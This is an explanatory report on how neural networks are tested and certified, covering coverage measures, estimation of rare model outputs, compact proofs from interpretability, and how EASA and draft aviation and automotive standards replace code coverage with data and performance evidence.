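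Collecting more images in the same way doesn't remove the bias. As evidence, Goldman and Tsotsos cite classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers built those sets by the same process as the originals. They accept an exception when all the images come from one source. For example, if a hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, one year's X-rays can serve as a random sample for that hospital.

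One recommendation is to judge a model's decision-making process instead of its accuracy. That would require a reliable account of the process, which current interpretability tools don't provide. Testing on random samples from real use seems more practical where testers can get them.

Developers of language models can sample real conversations, but the way people use the models changes over time, and attackers keep trying prompts until one works. Even a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 10,000 failures in ten million conversations.

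### Choosing tests from the outside

Random tests are good for estimating a failure rate but inefficient for finding faults. If a network fails on one in 1,000 inputs, a tester has to label about 1,000 inputs to find each failure. Several methods choose inputs that seem more likely to cause failures, without looking at neurons.

Testers can check whether a test set covers the conditions in which the system will operate. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) starts from the operational design domain, a description of the conditions a driving system is built for, such as weather, lighting and road type. Each test image is labelled with these conditions, and k-projection coverage measures how many combinations of k conditions the images include. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of values.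 Each image covers 45 of these pairs, so testers can realistically aim to cover them all.

Unlike a gap in activation coverage, a gap in the coverage of listed conditions describes the missing test. If no image shows snow at night, the suite can't have found a failure specific to snow at night. The measure can also suggest absurd scenes. Sahu and Carlan mention sun, snow and a rainbow together, and advise filtering suggestions by how likely they are. The method can't reveal a condition that nobody listed.

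Sahu and Carlan tried their process on a network that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks. Both performed worse on the extended test sets, which suggests that the new images exposed weaknesses. But the process also includes tests with noise and a measure based on activation patterns, so the overall drop doesn't show how much the operating conditions contributed.

For inputs without labels, Byun and colleagues measure diversity with manifold combination coverage. A separate model, trained on the input data, compresses each image into d numbers that capture its main variations. The tester divides each number's range into k sections with equal shares of the training data, and calculates

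coverage = (combinations of sections that the tests reach) / kᵈ

Two numbers with ten sections each give 100 combinations. A decoder can turn an unreached combination back into an image, so the tester can see what is missing. The choice of how many numbers and sections to use is as arbitrary as a neuron threshold, and eight numbers with ten sections each would give 100 million combinations. But the result doesn't depend on the network under test, so it stays valid when engineers retrain or replace that network.

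Byun and colleagues compared their measure of input diversity with activation coverage on nine networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and driving. Test suites chosen by input diversity matched the expected mix of inputs better and required fewer resources, while revealing nearly as many failures. Each measure's performance depended heavily on the dataset, the network and the settings. Ranking the inputs by priority before selecting them clearly improved the suites with every coverage measure.

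A common way to rank inputs is by the model's own uncertainty. A classifier gives each class a probability pᵢ, and the tester can calculate

uncertainty = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

A tester can rank inputs for labelling by subtracting the sum of the squared output probabilities from one. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give about 0.19, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give about 0.66, so the tester would label the second input first. The ranking needs only the model's outputs, and no correct answers in advance. But it puts confident mistakes at the bottom of the list, and those may be the most dangerous.

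None of these selected suites supports the 3/n bound, because their inputs don't occur in the same proportions as in use. Testers who want to find faults and also estimate a failure rate need a separate random sample.

### Estimating rare outputs

Some methods use a network's internals to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by ordinary sampling. They use activations as numbers in a calculation, which doesn't require interpreting them.

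Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer would choose a particular next token. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and random inputs from eight precisely defined sources, such as strings of English words. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

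Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. Suppose the output occurs exactly when the input contains a certain word, which appears in one in a million inputs. If the tester includes that word in half of the samples, each occurrence of the output counts as 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. The other samples count as zero, so the average is one in a million, which is the output's true probability.

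The method fails if the search never finds an input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton's alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, avoids the search. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. It turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones and counts how many would produce the rare token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

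Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates, partly because many were zero, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods without this adjustment. Their own method reaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the activations pass one level, a tenth of those pass the next, and so on, nine levels correspond to one in a billion. Their method had less bias than the decomposition method, and it beat the strongest competitor on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic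 failures might prefer overestimates.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses no test inputs. (The lead author is not the Wu of the 2024 paper, but Hilton worked on both.) The method starts from a formula for the distribution of inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes it, tracking the activations' averages, covariances and some higher-order statistics. For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. In a test on rare events, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that many samples could detect.

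Those networks were untrained, with random weights. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key open challenge, and think a solution will probably need a record of how training produced the weights. The experiments on transformers were also limited to inputs of independently drawn random tokens and outputs of a single token. A harmful plan that unfolds over thousands of tokens is much harder to define, let alone count.

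### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Explaining how a network works can also reduce the computation needed for a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copied the number that received the most attention.

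Without this explanation, the only exact proof is to run all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. With it, Gross and colleagues could check parts of the network separately and use far fewer combinations of numbers:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the network's three paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

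The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The shortest of the three proofs takes 16 times less computation than the middle one, but its guarantee is much weaker.

Wherever the explanation leaves something out, these proofs assume that the network behaves as badly as possible. A wrong or incomplete explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, whereas a misread feature label can mislead a tester without any warning. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach as a test of explanations, because a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. It also cites two later studies that use the approach.

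The main obstacle is structureless noise, Gross and colleagues' term for the small leftover effects that no explanation covers. Suppose ten components each have an unexplained error of 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are random, they largely cancel and typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for the full 1.0. In a deeper network, these worst cases build up until the guarantee is useless.

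Like other verification, compact proofs need a formal requirement, which can be "output the largest number" or any other score that a program can calculate. A better explanation of a chatbot's activations could shorten a proof about it, but wouldn't define what counts as a safe answer.

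## What do safety standards ask for instead of code coverage?

Aviation authorities still expect code coverage for the program that runs a neural network. For the learned weights, European guidance calls for evidence about data, operating conditions and performance. Its objectives for training and verifying networks don't mention activation coverage. The guidance isn't binding, and the aviation industry's own standard for machine learning is still a draft.

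### Rules for ordinary code

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets the required coverage according to how serious a failure would be:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Strictest coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | MC/DC |
| B | hazardous | decision coverage (close to branch coverage) |
| C | major | statement coverage |
| D | minor | none |

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has a similar scale that runs the other way, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. It "highly recommends" modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level D.

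These rules are easy to satisfy for a network. Suppose a program calculates each neuron's sum in a loop, using weights from a file, and then runs one line that outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. That line has a single condition, so MC/DC requires only that the sum be positive at least once and not positive at least once. One photograph is normally enough, because it activates some neurons and not others. Replacing every weight with a random number would reduce the network's accuracy to chance, but the same photograph would almost certainly still give 100% coverage.

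A programmer could instead write a separate "if" for each neuron. With 1,000 neurons, the tests would have to produce 2,000 outcomes, turning every neuron on at least once, which is neuron coverage (NC) with a threshold of zero, and off at least once. Or the programmer could use an instruction that returns the larger of the sum and zero, which leaves no decision to cover. All three programs compute the same outputs, so the amount of testing required would depend on how the programmer wrote the code.

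### Operating conditions and data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its alternative to code coverage in a concept paper on machine learning, which reached Issue 02 in March 2024. The paper lists objectives for companies seeking approval and suggests ways to meet them. EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, although it isn't a regulation.

EASA separates the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. The inference software goes through ordinary software assurance, so the usual coverage rules still apply to its code. Those rules are worth keeping because the code can contain ordinary mistakes. But a program with a wrongly copied weight could still reach full coverage, so EASA wants companies to check that converting the trained model into the inference model hasn't changed its properties. Companies can run the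 same test data through both versions, and EASA expects that they will also need specific techniques such as formal verification.

EASA asks for "learning assurance" for the trained model. For example, a company might seek approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images as part of a visual landing guidance system, which is one of the paper's use cases.

The company first defines the network's operational design domain, the conditions it is built for, which could include brightness, rain, and blur from the aircraft's vibration. Experts review whether the list of conditions and the range of each are complete. EASA expects the company to evaluate performance on all pairs of these conditions. This is equivalent to the k-projection coverage that Sahu and Carlan use, with k = 2. A test suite could cover every pair and still have no image that combines low sun, a wet runway and worn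 markings.

EASA wants the training, validation and test data to be complete and representative. The company can check completeness by counting the images in each combination of ranges. EASA warns that this kind of assessment usually takes extensive expert work. For images, a list of conditions may also be too crude, because nobody can list every possible background.

Representative data has the same proportions as the data that occurs in use, and this requirement can conflict with completeness. Suppose the network fails on 0.1% of images without snow and 5% of images with it, and snow is present in 1% of landings. The failure rate in use is then about 0.15%. If the company fills gaps in the data until half the test images show snow, the measured rate rises to 2.55%. The extra images help to find faults, but to estimate the failure rate in use, the company must weight the results by how often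 snow occurs.

EASA also requires a test set that is separate from the training data. If the company finds a problem in testing and retrains the network to fix it, it may need a new test set. Likewise, a network retrained on images from a coverage-guided tool needs fresh images for its final test.

### Performance beyond the test data

The company must also give a generalisation bound, a limit on how much the network's error rate in use could exceed the rate seen in development. One formula that EASA gives is

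gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures the complexity of the type of network. It is the largest number of examples that a network of that type could label in every possible yes-or-no combination, given suitable weights for each combination.

With a million examples, a VC dimension of 1,000 and δ at 5%, the gap is below 8.7 percentage points. Lowering that bound to one point would take about 125 million examples. With a million examples and a VC dimension of a million, the bound is 83 points, which is useless. Large networks easily reach a VC dimension that high, and EASA accepts that these bounds are often too loose unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data.

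For now, EASA suggests calculating bounds from test results. These bounds don't depend on the network's complexity, and the 3/n bound is a simple example. The drawback is that the company needs a large test set in addition to its training data.

Several other objectives concern what happens when something changes:

- **The training process:** the company analyses how changes to the training data, wrong labels or a different random start affect the result.
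- **Normal variation in the input:** the company tests whether disturbances such as sensor noise change the output anywhere in the operational design domain.
- **Adverse conditions:** the company tests rare cases, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial examples.

EASA considers formal verification promising for the last of these, but notes that current methods seem limited to local checks, such as those on small changes to one image.

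Requirements must also cover monitoring in operation. The system must check whether conditions are still within the domain, detect unfamiliar inputs, monitor performance and record data. EASA doesn't currently accept networks that keep learning in use.

### Is there a substitute for unexecuted code?

In DO-178C, structural coverage belongs to a step that verifies the verification itself, by checking that the tests were thorough enough. EASA's guidance has a step with almost the same name, which is supposed to increase confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. Activation coverage would naturally belong here. Instead, EASA lists these checks on the trained model:

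- The test procedures and results are correct, and the company has justified any discrepancies.
- The company has verified every requirement.
- The performance evaluation covers all pairs of operating conditions.
- The stability tests cover the whole operational design domain.

All of these concern requirements, inputs and outputs. They avoid the arbitrariness of counting neurons, but they don't produce an equivalent of code coverage's list of unexecuted lines. If the network learned to treat a particular airline's logo as part of a runway, the company could pass every check without noticing, unless someone had thought of logos or a test image happened to show one.

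EASA says that explainability work during development also helps show that a system has no unintended functions. But current interpretability tools often miss hidden behaviour, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that there is none.

The same difficulty arises when a company buys a trained model. EASA wants the company to analyse any functions it doesn't need and prepare to deactivate them. In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the code for a function and remove or block it. Suppose a network recognises 80 kinds of object and the company needs only aircraft. An engineer can disconnect the other 79 outputs, but the neurons that fed them may also help to recognise aircraft. Disconnecting the bird output stops the system from reporting birds, but what the network learned about birds remains and might still affect how it classifies a distant aircraft.

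### The draft industry standard

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The committee is now writing a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

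SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, explains why the committee wants a separate process for machine learning. Engineers can trace ordinary source code to functional requirements, but a network's detailed design comes from training, and nobody can trace it directly to the system's purpose. Ashmore and Banks make a similar argument about why code coverage doesn't carry over to networks.

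The presentation describes a performance-based approach in which "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A network that misses the runway in one image out of 1,000 could therefore meet its requirement if the rest of the aircraft can cope with the miss. The slides mention neither structural nor activation coverage, but they are only an overview, and the full draft may mention them.

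The committee has also limited where companies can use the standard. The first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and don't keep learning in use. For airborne systems, it applies only up to level C, so a company can't use it if the safety assessment finds that a failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

DO-178C requires nothing stricter than statement coverage at level C. The new standard excludes the functions for which aviation authorities expect MC/DC, so it doesn't need a replacement for MC/DC. The committee presents this limit as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology. A company would need some other route to approval for a function at level A.

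Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and at that time the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A second issue is supposed to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

### Activation measures as optional evidence

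Companies propose their own means of meeting EASA's objectives, so they could still offer activation measures as supporting evidence. The most plausible use is to judge whether data resembles the inputs expected for the network. EASA's general standard requires any tool that does this to give a high probability that data belongs to the expected distribution when it does, and a low probability when it doesn't.

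Such a tool could use boundary coverage or surprise, which would fit the uses Ashmore and Banks suggested. The company would have to show that the tool works on the company's own network and data, since surprise worked well on some networks and poorly on others.

A high neuron coverage (NC) figure would be harder to use, because no objective in EASA's learning assurance process corresponds to it. At most, a company could use inactive neurons to suggest further tests, then submit the results.

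### The next set of rules

EASA's guidance is gradually becoming regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

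That section of the AI Act covers subjects including risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance, but does not specify any measure of internal coverage.

EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026. EASA (2026) says this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August.

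EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities suggests that the agency's priorities haven't changed. EASA (2026) lists questions that authorities could ask companies about how they selected and labelled their data, whether their evidence includes abnormal and rare conditions, and how they will detect falling performance after deployment. None of the questions is about how much of the network the tests activated. EASA also acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, which is how engineers normally develop aviation systems.

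### Cars and general AI standards

ISO published a specification on AI safety in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. Like EASA's guidance, it covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in operation. ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional software around a network, so car makers also have to treat the code and the learned weights separately.

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), an international technical report on testing AI, does list several neuron coverage measures. Technical reports give information rather than set requirements, so a developer can't fail to comply with this one because of low coverage. It came out in the same year as several of the main negative studies and before the work on large language models.

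Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 15 standards and several hundred papers in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*. They describe two ways to judge whether a network's tests are adequate, coverage of its neurons and coverage of its possible inputs. But the ISO definitions of robustness they quote are about performance. One draft standard defines robustness as how well a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", which a tester can measure without recording the network's activations.

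The definition is too broad to test literally, because nobody can try every circumstance. Another ISO draft makes it more manageable by defining a network's domain as a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. EASA's operational design domain is similar. Wang and colleagues still see a need for standard certification procedures or good benchmarks.

Aviation guidance so far offers little to developers of language models. Issue 02 mentions them as a subject for later guidance, and EASA included them among the emerging technologies for discussion at a September 2026 event. Learning assurance would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because the process starts with a list of operating conditions. A runway camera may have only a few main conditions, but nobody has a comparable list of everything people might ask a chatbot.
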